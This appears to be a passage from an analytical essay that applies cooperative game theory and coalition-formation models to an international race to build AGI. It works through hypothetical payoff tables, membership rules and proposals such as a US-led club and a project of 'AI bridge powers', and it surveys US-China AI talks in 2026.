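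Suppose coalitions split their earnings equally in the game with totals of 30, 23 and 24. Under open membership, two single players each gain 0.5 by merging, and the outsider then joins them to get 8 instead of 2. Nobody leaves after that, because a player who left alone would get 2. Each player ends up with 8, down from 10 at the start.

Open membership works better in the race. Suppose partners in a club gain equally over racing separately, and the single project divides its payoff by the externality-free value. If A and B form a club, C gets 5 outside it and 31.17 by joining. If B and C form a club, A gets 70 outside and 112.67 by joining. No program gains by leaving the single project on its own, so the project forms and lasts.

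But A might want to keep C out, since A gets 116.5 in a club with B and only 112.67 in the single project. Exclusive membership lets A refuse C. However, B and C would each prefer a club with the other (35 each) to the single project (31.17) or a club with A (18.5).

de Clippel and Serrano call a coalition strictly dominant if every member prefers it to any alternative, whatever the others do. BC is strictly dominant here. A would like a partner, but B and C both prefer each other, so they unite against A and the total stays at 140. The single project, worth 175, never forms.

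The same happens under the averaging value, which gives B and C 33.92 each in the single project. McQuillin's value gives them 36.67 each, so they would rather include A. A still prefers a club with one partner, but neither B nor C would accept 18.5. The choice between extended Shapley values can therefore determine whether a single project forms.

Such failures can also occur without externalities. De Clippel and Serrano give an example in which three players earn 18 together, the pairs earn 16, 14 and 12, and single players earn nothing. The Shapley value of the whole game is (7, 6, 5), but the first two players can get 8 each as a pair, so they exclude the third. In both this example and the race, the players commit to a rule for dividing gains before choosing partners. If A could instead offer B and C slightly more than 35 each in the race, it would keep nearly 105 and the single project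 would form.

### Sequential proposals

In another group of models, one player proposes a coalition and the invited players accept or refuse in turn. The first to refuse makes the next proposal. Once a coalition forms, it is permanent, and the remaining players continue without it. Bloch's *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* sets the division of each coalition's payoff in advance, while Vohra and Ray's *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* (1998) lets the players bargain over it.

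When all players are alike and patient, the outcome is fairly easy to calculate. In *Coalition Formation*, Ray and Vohra (2013) explain that members then share almost equally, because a player who refuses an offer gets to make the next one. The first coalition therefore forms at the size that gives the highest earnings per member, given how its members predict the others will respond. The same calculation then applies to the remaining players.

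In a race between three programs with capability 1 each and the usual rules, a program that stayed alone would face the other two as a pair and get about 16. Each member of the pair would get 62, and each member of a project of all three would get 58. Two programs therefore unite and leave the third out, even though including it would raise the total for all three by 35.

With five equal programs, the model predicts a bloc of three against a bloc of two. The three earn 36 each, compared with 35 each in a project of all five and about 34 each in a bloc of four. Once the three unite, the other two raise their earnings from about 5 each to 16 by uniting too. The margin between 36 and 35 is small, and a risk of disaster above about 22% would reverse the result.

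Near-equal sharing makes the pair attractive in the three-program race. Ray and Vohra consider a "ringleader" who chooses the coalition, divides a fixed fraction of its worth equally and keeps the rest. In this race, the ringleader would invite both other programs if the fraction were below about 93%. A ringleader that keeps more of what an extra member adds has more reason to admit that member.

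When there are externalities, even a ringleader who keeps everything may make a choice that lowers total earnings. In another of Ray and Vohra's examples, six players could form two groups of three, with each group earning 4, for a total of 8. But after one group of three forms, the next ringleader prefers a pair that earns 5, which cuts the first group's earnings to 2. The first ringleader anticipates this and forms a pair that earns 3 instead. The players end up in two pairs with two left single, and their total is 7.

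Montero also finds that the outcome can be inefficient when proposers are chosen at random, even if every possible set of coalitions would profit from merging. That condition prevents delay, but inefficient coalitions can still form.

### Renegotiation and failed partnerships

Permanent agreements may be too rigid an assumption for states. If the pair in the equal race could renegotiate, it could later admit the third program and share the extra 35. Its agreement would protect both members during the talks, since neither could lose its place without consenting. Ray and Vohra report that renegotiation eventually leads to an efficient outcome in games without externalities if players are "benign", meaning that they prefer others to be better off when they themselves lose nothing. They cite bargaining and other experiments that support this assumption, including some in which people gave up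 part of their payoff for a better joint result.

With externalities, players can remain stuck in a bad coalition. In Ray and Vohra's "failed partnership", players 1 and 2 get 5 each as partners and player 3 gets nothing. If the partnership dissolved, all three would get 6 each. But players 2 and 3 could then become partners and get 10 each, leaving player 1 with nothing, so player 1 refuses to dissolve it.

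Something similar could happen to an allied club. Suppose the club AB performed poorly and earned only 120, less than the 126 that A and B would earn racing separately. A might still refuse to dissolve it if B would then join C and leave A with 70.

Players 2 and 3 could pay player 1 for its consent, which would solve the problem in the failed partnership. But Ray and Vohra also describe a game in which every partnership is bad for everyone. If large payments are possible, players form these partnerships anyway so that others will pay them to separate, and they never settle on the efficient outcome.

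In *Multilateral contracting with externalities*, Gomes reaches a more hopeful result for projects that are better together. He models players who write and renegotiate contracts, and finds no bargaining delays if the grand coalition is efficient. If it is inefficient and externalities are positive, delays arise and some of the loss may remain even when bargaining is almost frictionless.

### Breaking away and arriving in order

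*Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) defines a rule under which a subgroup can leave its coalition but cannot merge with players outside it. A subgroup deciding whether to leave predicts any further breakups. In the race, a single project survives under this rule if it divides its value in one of the stable ways found earlier, such as 101 for A and 37 each for B and C. A would get only 70 by leaving, because B and C would stay together. But in the game with totals of 30, 23 and 24, every division of the grand coalition's total leaves some pair with 16 or less, and that pair could earn 21 by leaving.

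Maskin's procedure, in which players arrive in order and bid for later arrivals, gives another prediction. His own example has positive externalities. Three players earn 24 together, the pairs 12, 13 and 14, and any player gets 9 by staying outside a pair. Suppose the players arrive in the order 1, 2, 3:

1. If player 2 refused to join player 1, they would compete for player 3. Player 1 would bid up to $13 - 9 = 4$ and player 2 up to $14 - 9 = 5$.
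2. Player 2 would win by paying 4 and keep 10, so player 1 must offer it 10 to join.
3. Player 3 could then get 9 by staying outside, so it must also receive at least 9.
4. Player 1 would have only 5 left after paying both. It prefers to stay out and get 9 while the others form a pair.

The grand coalition fails in every order of arrival, but in the race it forms in every order. A program that stays out gets only 70 if it is A and 5 if it is B or C, so the first to arrive can pay the other two those amounts and still keep at least 100 of the 175. Under the same bidding, in the game with totals of 30, 23 and 24, the first player would recruit the others for 2 each and keep 20, so the grand coalition would form even though it earns 6 less than the players do separately.

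In 2003, Maskin claimed that an efficient grand coalition forms whenever externalities are negative or absent. De Clippel and Serrano point out that his proof covers only three players. In their four-player example, discussed earlier, the players could earn 120 together but end up in two pairs that earn 100 and 10. They note that the same happens in a slightly modified version with strictly negative externalities.

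| Formation rule | Game with totals 30, 23 and 24 | Race between A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Open membership | All three, total 24 | ABC, total 175 |
| Exclusive membership, division fixed by the externality-free value | A pair, total 23 | BC against A, total 140 |
| Binding agreements, subgroups may leave | A pair, total 23 | ABC, total 175 |
| Maskin's bidding | All three, total 24 | ABC, total 175 |

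None of these rules keeps the players separate in the first game, although staying separate gives the highest total. To do so, they would need an agreement prohibiting mergers. Ray and Vohra doubt that players who have given up all their other agreements could enforce this one, but they mention a partial parallel in clauses that stop a departing employee from joining a competitor.

### Climate agreements and races

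Economists have studied coalition formation most closely for climate agreements, where the incentives are nearly the reverse of those in a race. Countries outside an agreement benefit when its members cut emissions. An agreement usually counts as stable if no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability).

Agreements that pass this test tend to be small. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews results from the 1990s in which typically only two or three countries join without extra incentives. With quadratic costs and benefits, at most four join, however many countries there are. When countries differ, larger agreements can be stable, but mainly if they include countries that contribute little.

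The incentive to leave can also prevent any agreement from lasting. Ray and Vohra consider three countries that get 12 each if all cooperate and 6 each if none do. If two cooperate, they get 7 each and the third, which free-rides, gets 16. When agreements last one period, the two can split up temporarily to bring the free-rider back, as in Chander's pollution example. Leaving then yields 16 followed by 6 instead of 12 twice, so a country stays unless it discounts the second period by more than a third. If the free-rider gets 19 instead of 16, a country always does better by leaving. The countries then cycle through full cooperation, free-riding by one country, and no cooperation, and average 9.67 each per period.

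An outsider in a race has no such reason to stay out. C gets 5 while A and B work together, but would get 14 if they separated. Eyckmans and colleagues report that most models predict a grand coalition under negative externalities because outsiders want to join, but that cooperation is harder to achieve when players differ.

Outsiders may form their own bloc if the club refuses them. If the race also includes a program D with capability 1, C and D earn about 5 each when A and B unite. Merging raises C and D's joint earnings from 10 to 32 and reduces the club's from 130 to 108. By contrast, if two countries outside a climate agreement cooperated, their emission cuts would help its members.

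Membership rules therefore have different effects when mergers help outsiders than when they harm them. For games where mergers help outsiders, Finus and Rundshagen (2009) find in *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games* that agreements are easier to sustain under exclusive than under open membership, and when forming a coalition requires more consensus. Their earlier paper, *How the Rules of Coalition Formation Affect Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (2003), compares six such rules and allows countries to differ in any way. In the AGI race, where mergers harm outsiders, open membership produces a single project, and the right to refuse members can prevent that outcome.

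The contrast weakens if research leaks. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* finds that a research coalition of all firms would be socially efficient but rarely forms under either membership rule, because firms free-ride on each other's results. In the leaky version of the race described earlier, A gains from its rivals' merger once programs can use more than about 42% of each other's capability. AGI programs would then share some incentives with countries in a climate agreement.

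### When a club gains by excluding a rival

Suppose A and B have formed a club and C asks to join. C's entry would raise the club's earnings from 135 to 175, and C must receive at least the 5 it gets outside. Let $L$ be what C's membership costs through leaks, slower decisions and similar problems. The club can gain by admitting C if

$$175 - L - 5 > 135, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad L < 35$$

The threshold of 35 equals what the programs gain by removing the 20% risk of disaster, so with a 10% risk it would be 17.5. A club that thinks racing is safe would exclude C to avoid even a small loss.

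In this case, the club's interests match those of the three programs as a group. Admitting C leaves no program outside the club to be harmed, and the club excludes C only when exclusion gives the higher total. But the calculation ignores people without a program, who would also suffer in a disaster. Counting their losses would justify admitting C at a higher cost.

Once C has joined, no rival remains to overtake the project, so slower decisions matter mainly because they delay the benefits. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the delay would have to be about four and a half years to reduce the value of 175 by 35.

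Leaks are a bigger problem because they can let C demand more. Suppose C would learn enough as a member to double its capability. It could then leave and race A and B with capability 2 against their 3, which would earn it 32 instead of 5. The club would have to give C at least 32 to keep it, leaving at most 143 for A and B, only 8 more than they would have without C. If membership raised C's capability above about 2.2, the club would do better to exclude it, even if admitting it had no other downside.

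A fixed division can also make exclusion more likely. If the externality-free value set C's share at 31.17, A and B would keep about 144 together, and a cost of 9 to them from admitting C would be enough to exclude it. Even without that cost, they might disagree about admitting C, since A would lose about 4 and B would gain about 13. B could compensate A, but if such payments are impossible and A has a veto, A can keep C out.

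The threshold is lower when another rival would remain outside. With D also racing, admitting C leaves the risk of disaster at 20%. If C and D would otherwise stay separate, admitting C raises the club's earnings from about 130 to 138, and C needs about 5 of that. A cost of 3 is then enough to justify excluding C. If C and D would otherwise unite and split their 32 equally, C needs 16, but the club gains 30 because it would have earned only 108 against them. It can then bear a cost of almost 14. The prospect of C and D uniting therefore gives the club a reason to admit one of them.

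### Joining and leaving one at a time

Grabisch and colleagues model how an agreement forms together with how its gains are divided. Their process starts from any coalition and changes it one country at a time. A country joins or leaves if it benefits from doing so, and if several would benefit, one is chosen at random. The process ends when no country wants to move, but it can also cycle. It is a Markov process because the next step depends only on the current coalition.

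A country's payoff along one path is the sum of the changes in the coalition's worth at the steps where that country moved. Its overall payoff is the average over all paths, weighted by their probabilities. If the coalition always grows until everyone has joined, and every order is equally likely, this average is the Shapley value. The method also works when the process stops at a smaller coalition.

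Suppose the process in the race stops at the club AB. If A joined first, it gets 112 and B gets the 23 that it adds. If B joined first, it gets 14 and A gets 121. If both orders are equally likely, A gets 116.5 on average and B gets 18.5. This is the same division that gave them equal gains over racing separately.

A path on which a member leaves can give that member less than it could get alone. If A joins first, B and C follow, and A then leaves, A is credited with 112 for joining and loses 105 for leaving. That leaves it with 7, though it could get 70 by itself against B and C. Grabisch and colleagues therefore consider only paths that give each country at least what it could get alone, reasoning that a far-sighted country wouldn't start on any other path.

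They also find that a stable agreement can be larger if a country must pay to leave. In the climate case, the fee discourages free-riding. In the race, a program that leaves a single joint project on its own already does badly unless it takes valuable knowledge with it, so an exit fee would matter most when it can take such knowledge. If C could earn 32 by leaving with what it had learned, a fee of 20 would reduce this to 12, and the club's gain from admitting C would rise from 8 to 28.

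The remaining members would have to be able to collect the fee from a state that had just left. Grabisch and colleagues point out that Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol and the United States from the Paris Agreement after signing. A deposit paid on joining would be easier to enforce, but C might be unwilling to give one to the two programs it had been racing against.

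## Applying the method to proposed AGI projects

Nobody appears to have published a partition function for an actual AGI project, although such models exist for other industries. *Modelling transfer profits as externalities in a cooperative game-theoretic model* (2019) builds one for natural gas networks, where cooperating countries can send gas through pipelines on an outsider's territory. For each coalition structure, the model calculates the gas flows, then adds up the transport costs that one coalition's members impose on another's and the fees the first group pays the second. It uses these totals to adjust the outsiders' worths.

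Most of what matters in a race to AGI can't be measured the way gas flows and transport costs can. But one can still list the entries a proposal requires, check which of them data can narrow down, and see which conclusions hold without the rest. The test case is again the race between A, B and C, with hypothetical figures that only illustrate the method.

### A US-led club

The most concrete plan for an allied club comes from Forethought, which included a draft treaty in a 2026 note and warned that many of the specifics are probably wrong. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Later members, including companies, could buy another 23% in stages. The last 10% would go to countries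 "in good standing".

A country outside the club is in good standing if it verifiably doesn't train frontier models without the club's permission and doesn't attack members. In return, it gets a share of the profits, restricted access to the club's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty. Other outsiders lose all AI-related trade.

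If the nine founders and China were ten separate players, the partition function would have 562,595 entries. If we treat the eight founders other than the US as a single player, the allies, there are three players and only ten entries.

| Coalition structure | How it could arise | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| US, allies and China separate | Talks fail and the allies build their own system | 3 |
| US and allies against China | The club forms | 2 |
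| Allies and China against the US | The allies change sides | 2 |
| US and China against the allies | The two leaders make a deal | 2 |
| All together | China accepts the club's invitation | 1 |

To ask whether China would unite with another rival, such as Russia, a modeller would need a fourth player and 37 entries.

The first and third rows reflect threats that Forethought thinks allies could make to get a share of control. They could build an "Airbus for AGI", supply China with chipmaking equipment, or stop supplying the US. The race rules cover a change of sides but not an embargo. When B joins C, A keeps its capability of 2. But according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands provide parts of the chip supply chain that nobody can currently replace. If the Dutch stopped selling to American projects, US capability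 would fall over time. A coalition structure records who works with whom, but not whether separate coalitions still trade. The first and third rows therefore each need two versions, one with trade and one without, which brings the total to 15 entries.

Countries in good standing don't fit neatly either, because they receive a share without being members. The simplest solution is to treat such a country as a member that contributes restraint instead of capability. Suppose C stops its program, leaving A and B with the only project. The risk of disaster then disappears, and the project earns 175. C could get 5 by continuing to race, so it needs at least 5/175 of the project, or about 2.9%, to stop.

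The full 10% would easily cover that. But Forethought would distribute it among all countries in good standing, half of it equally and half by population. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so it would get a little under 1%. In the race, a share of that size is worth about 1.5 to C, well short of 5. Access to trade would have to make up the difference. The offer looks much better for a country with no program of its own, because that country would give up almost nothing.

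### A project without the United States or China

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial talent and computing power that can't keep up with the frontier alone. They argue that such countries otherwise have to choose between depending on foreign systems and falling behind. Leicht (2026) gives an example of such dependence in *The Moonshot*. The US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, over domestic cybersecurity concerns, and US allies lost access as a side effect.

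Leicht estimates that a competitive project would cost about \$500 billion over four years. Chips and data centres account for \$275–300 billion and staff for about \$65 billion. Another \$80 billion would go towards maintaining voters' support, for instance through electricity subsidies and payments to regions that host data centres. With smaller items such as buying existing AI companies and renting computing power, the total is \$486–511 billion. He claims only that the figures have the right order of magnitude. Outside the essay, he has said that he expects each six months of delay to add about \$100 billion.

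He would start with the EU, Canada and Australia (the core) and invite the UK, Japan and South Korea, which he thinks are more likely to stay close to the US. Counting the core and the invited countries as one player each, there are four players with the US and China, and the partition function has 37 entries. The five most relevant coalition structures contain 14 of them.

| Coalition structure | How it could arise | Entries |
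|---|---|---|
| Core, invited states, US and China all separate | The core goes ahead alone | 4 |
| Core and invited states together, US and China separate | The full project forms and its rivals stay apart | 3 |
| Core and invited states together, US and China together | The full project forms and its rivals unite | 2 |
| US and invited states together, core and China separate | The US wins over the invited states | 3 |
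| US, core and invited states together, China separate | A US-led club absorbs the project | 2 |

Leicht is most concerned about members leaving for the US. The US might offer the UK large investments in data centres and an exemption from export controls, and he doubts that the UK would refuse. A modeller could measure the harm from such a departure by comparing the core's value in the first and fourth rows.

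Leicht disagrees with Abecassis and colleagues about what the project is worth if it falls short of the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues say that even then it would bring home researchers, build infrastructure and produce useful datasets. Leicht thinks such a project isn't worth having. He argues that countries need their own frontier model only if the US restricts access to the best systems, and that second place doesn't help them in that case. If access stays open, he says, they can buy American models for much less. This argument seems right about the main purpose of the project, but it doesn't show that the by-products are worthless.

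The cost estimate allows a rough check even though nobody knows the value of winning. Suppose the project raises its members' chance of winning by 10 percentage points and the race carries a 20% risk of disaster. If a losing project is worth nothing, the members break even when

$$0.8 \times 0.1 \times \text{prize} = 500 \text{ billion dollars}$$

which requires a prize of \$6.25 trillion. After a year's delay the cost would be \$700 billion and the required prize \$8.75 trillion, even if the delay didn't reduce the chance of winning. Valuable by-products would lower both figures, while extra danger from an additional racer would raise them.

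### What current data can bound

Computing power is the easiest input to measure. Abecassis and colleagues put the US share of global AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. They also report the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips (a standard AI chip) in the US in October 2025, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7. It is tempting to use these figures as capabilities in the race formula. With the same 140 to share, the worths when all three race separately would be:

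| Power to which the formula raises capability | US | China | Rest of the G7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 23 | 8 |
| 2 | 133 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 139 | 1.4 | 0.05 |

With the same data, estimates of the value of the rest of the G7 range from 0.05 to 8. Better chip counts would hardly narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty is about how much computing power improves the odds.

The figures also don't match the proposed coalitions. The rest of the G7 includes members of Leicht's core, such as France and Germany, as well as Japan and the UK, which he would only invite. It leaves out South Korea and the Netherlands, which matter because they make chips and chipmaking equipment. The project itself would also change these figures. Leicht thinks it would need about 3 million chips of a newer type, roughly 38 times the 79,000, and it would have to buy them from American firms. The project's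 value therefore depends on whether the US allows the sale.

Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the US and China. At most 87 of the 100 could therefore "come home", but the count is weak evidence of how many would.

A country without a project could still use open models, which anyone can download and run, so the lag of those models limits how far behind it would be. Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at about three months for some capabilities and more than six months for open models in general. Suppose a follower faces a single leader and they share 140. If each month of lead multiplies the leader's odds by 1.08, as in Gan's model, the follower is worth 62 with a three-month lag and 54 with a six-month lag. If each month doubles the odds, the follower is worth 16 or 2. The lag could also depend on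 the coalition structure, so today's figures may not hold. Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to oppose open releases once models become dangerous enough, and a closed club would have little reason to publish its best work.

No data constrain the payoff from winning or the chance of disaster, since neither a win nor a disaster has happened yet. If every entry is proportional to the prize, doubling the prize doubles all the worths and leaves the percentage shares unchanged. The size of the prize then matters only when members compare it with something fixed, such as a \$500 billion bill. The chance of disaster doesn't cancel out this way, because only rival projects face it.

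### Alliances and talks up to November 2026

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the US and China would start talks on advanced AI by November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing models, and the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

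None of this makes the US and China a coalition in the sense used here, because they don't pool resources or divide what they earn. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes new American export curbs just before the summit, which produced no major breakthrough. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit the US would not allow any global regulation that could restrain AI. A single project of all the capable states therefore looks unlikely, and the entries that matter most are those in which at least two sides are still racing.

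The talks could still change those entries by making the race safer. Suppose they cut the race's risk of disaster from 20% to 15%. The racers' expected total would rise from 140 to about 149, and the gain from a single project would fall from 35 to 26. No division of the single project's value would then be stable, because stability requires a race risk of at least 17.6%. Successful safety talks between rivals could therefore make a joint project harder to sustain, though everyone would be better off than in the more dangerous race.

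Among the bridge powers, Canada and the EU have moved closest to pooling. In October 2026 Canada joined the EU's supercomputing network, which gives its researchers and companies the chance to use machines such as Germany's JUPITER, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. The same week, Canada announced an investment of up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in the AI company Cohere, which is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha, as Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere* reports. The investment is well under 1% of Leicht's estimate, and the two governments haven't agreed to build or own a frontier system together. Still, shared machines and companies lower the cost of uniting later, which makes it more likely that outsiders will combine. In the race, B and C unite only if merging costs them less than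 the 42 they gain.

Broader groups have agreed on even less. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that G7 leaders have discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for AI, which might one day become the basis of a US-led club. In November, Canada, France and several other states signed a declaration on AI safety with ten AI companies. The US and China did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The declaration covers testing and early warnings but doesn't pool development, so it leaves the coalition structure unchanged, though it may affect the risk of disaster.

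### Fixed shares and shares that members can reopen

Forethought's plan sets the founders' shares at the start. Suppose A and B do the same when they form their club, which earns 135 against C. At that point, nobody knows whether B and C could work together if the club collapsed. If they could, B might join C for half of their joint earnings. Otherwise, all three would race separately.

| If the club collapses | A needs at least | B needs at least | Shares for A that keep both in |
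|---|---|---|---|
| All three race separately | 112 | 14 | 83% to 90% |
| B joins C | 70 | 35 | 52% to 74% |

The two ranges don't overlap, so no fixed share works in both cases. If the club used Forethought's 52 to 15 split between the US and the other founders, A would get about 78%, which is too little in the first case and too much in the second. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that licensing rights could be based on contributions. A contributes two thirds of the club's capability, so its proportional share would be 67%, which works only if B could join C.

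If the members renegotiate their shares, they can adjust the split as their alternatives change. For example, A could take 116.5 while B and C are unable to cooperate, and 100 once C makes B a serious offer of 35.

A fixed ratio can also fail after a member leaves. Suppose all three programs form a single project and divide the payoff by McQuillin's value, with 101.67 for A and 36.67 each for B and C. If C leaves and A and B keep the same ratio, A gets 99 of their 135. If A thinks B and C would stay apart, it will leave too, because it can get 112 alone. If A and B instead renegotiated their shares after C left, A could get 116.5 and their project would continue.

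Fixed shares, however, have an advantage when outsiders merge. In the race with program D, suppose that A and B sign their agreement while C and D are separate, and that it gives A and B equal gains over racing alone. C and D then merge.

| | Before C and D unite | After, with fixed shares | After, with reopened shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 109.7 | 90.9 | 82.8 |
| B | 20.6 | 17.1 | 25.2 |
| Club AB | 130.3 | 108.0 | 108.0 |

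If shares are fixed, the merger reduces A's and B's payoffs by a sixth each, so they have the same reason to prevent it. If shares are reopened, B gains from the merger and might even encourage it.

A mixed rule avoids much of this problem. The members keep fixed shares unless one of them could get more elsewhere, in which case they raise that member's payment only to that amount. If C offers B 35, the club pays B 35 and A keeps 100. If C and D merge but B could still only race alone, B's fallback of about 8 is below the 17 it already receives, so its payment stays the same. If C and D invited B to join them and split the joint earnings equally, B could get 36 and the club would have to match that. The rule depends on the members being able to tell a real offer from a bluff, and it gives B a reason to look for offers.

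Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications system, renegotiated its members' voting shares on a schedule. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the US had 60.1% of the votes. That share fell as new members joined, but could not drop below 50.5%. Forethought explains that the Europeans, who negotiated as a bloc, accepted these terms in return for a promise to renegotiate. They had considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. All sides expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position. The agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the US share at 40%.

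Forethought's AGI treaty copies this feature. Members would settle the permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. This timing could work against the allies. In the race, A's fallback is at most 112 while A could still lose. If A gained sole control of a working AGI, its fallback could approach the full 175, leaving the others almost nothing to bargain with. Unless the project's safeguards prevent A from gaining sole control, allies would do better to reopen the terms before AGI arrives, or whenever a specified event occurs.

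### States can break their promises

Cooperative game theory assumes binding agreements, but no court can force a powerful state to honour one. The November declaration on AI safety is voluntary, and a legal scholar quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* expects it to fail because nobody will follow up on it.

An agreement needs less enforcement if no member gains by leaving it. In the race, a single project that gives A 101 and B and C 37 each offers every program and every pair more than they would get by leaving, as long as the remaining programs stay together. Calculating what programs would get by leaving is therefore most useful when promises are hard to enforce.

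Members can also make leaving more expensive. Leicht proposes that governments commit most of the money, talent and infrastructure in advance and lose their equity if they withdraw. Suppose B receives 18.5 in its club with A and could get 35 from C. A deposit of 16.5 would be enough to keep B from leaving. But C can afford to offer B up to 65, which would require a deposit of 46.5, more than twice what B earns from the club. A rich outsider could refund what the departing member forfeits, and in Leicht's proposal the likely outsider is the US.

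This reply is weakest once the project has built something worth seizing. Half of the club's data centres would be in the US, which could take them over. Forethought therefore proposes kill switches that every founder's leadership can use. It also proposes encrypting the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) and dividing them among the founders, so that decrypting them requires the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If these safeguards worked, they would keep A's fallback low without relying on A's promises. Forethought recommends the encryption only "if technically feasible".

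### Power is hard to transfer

The worths in the race table are totals that members can divide however they like, but control over an AGI project doesn't divide that way. With 52% of the votes, the US would decide every ordinary question alone.

Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would require two thirds of the votes. The US would need support from later members or from all the other founders, whose votes would bring the total to 67%. But companies that buy equity get no votes, so if they bought the whole 23% on offer, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could make these decisions alone. Forethought's main proposal also requires the consent of two thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty omits that condition. Under the draft treaty, a change in who buys the shares could therefore give the US full control without changing how profits are divided.

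The parties can settle control first and then use money to balance the result. Suppose A, B and C form a single project worth 175, of which 60 is the value of control and 115 is money, and A has all the control. If B and C would stay together after A left, a division is stable when A gets between 95 and 105 in total. A can therefore take 41 in money, for a total of 101, and B and C can take 37 each. This approach works as long as A's control is worth no more than 105. Above that, B and C would share less than the 70 they could earn by leaving, unless A paid them from its own budget.

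This response is only partly convincing, because it still puts a price on control, which some states may refuse to sell. Game theorists also study games without transferable payoffs, in which each coalition has a set of possible outcomes instead of a single total. A modeller could then require, for example, that no member control the project alone. This would be more realistic but would require even more information than a partition function.

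### The numbers are guesses

Every figure in the example race is invented, and a table for real projects would contain many guesses. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let each group assign probabilities to the ways outsiders might regroup. This accounts for uncertainty about who will work with whom, but not about what each coalition would earn.

Some conclusions don't depend on the least certain numbers. No fixed share works in both cases above, because A's 112 and B's 35 add up to more than the club's 135. All three values assume a race between at least two sides, so each is a fraction of the same 140. Changing the prize or the risk of disaster scales them equally, and the conflict remains. It also remains for any exponent above about 1.6. When the exponent is 3, the conflict arises only if A is at least a third stronger than either B or C. Someone who knows only that one program is well ahead and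 that size matters a great deal can therefore expect trouble with fixed shares.

Other conclusions are much more fragile. No division of a single project is stable if the risk of disaster is 17%, but some are at 19%. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely, so governments shouldn't base a treaty on whether they think it is above or below the threshold. Even the result about fixed shares assumes a fairly steep contest. Gan's calibration implies an exponent of about 0.44, and at that value A and B would earn less together than apart, so they would have no reason to form a club.
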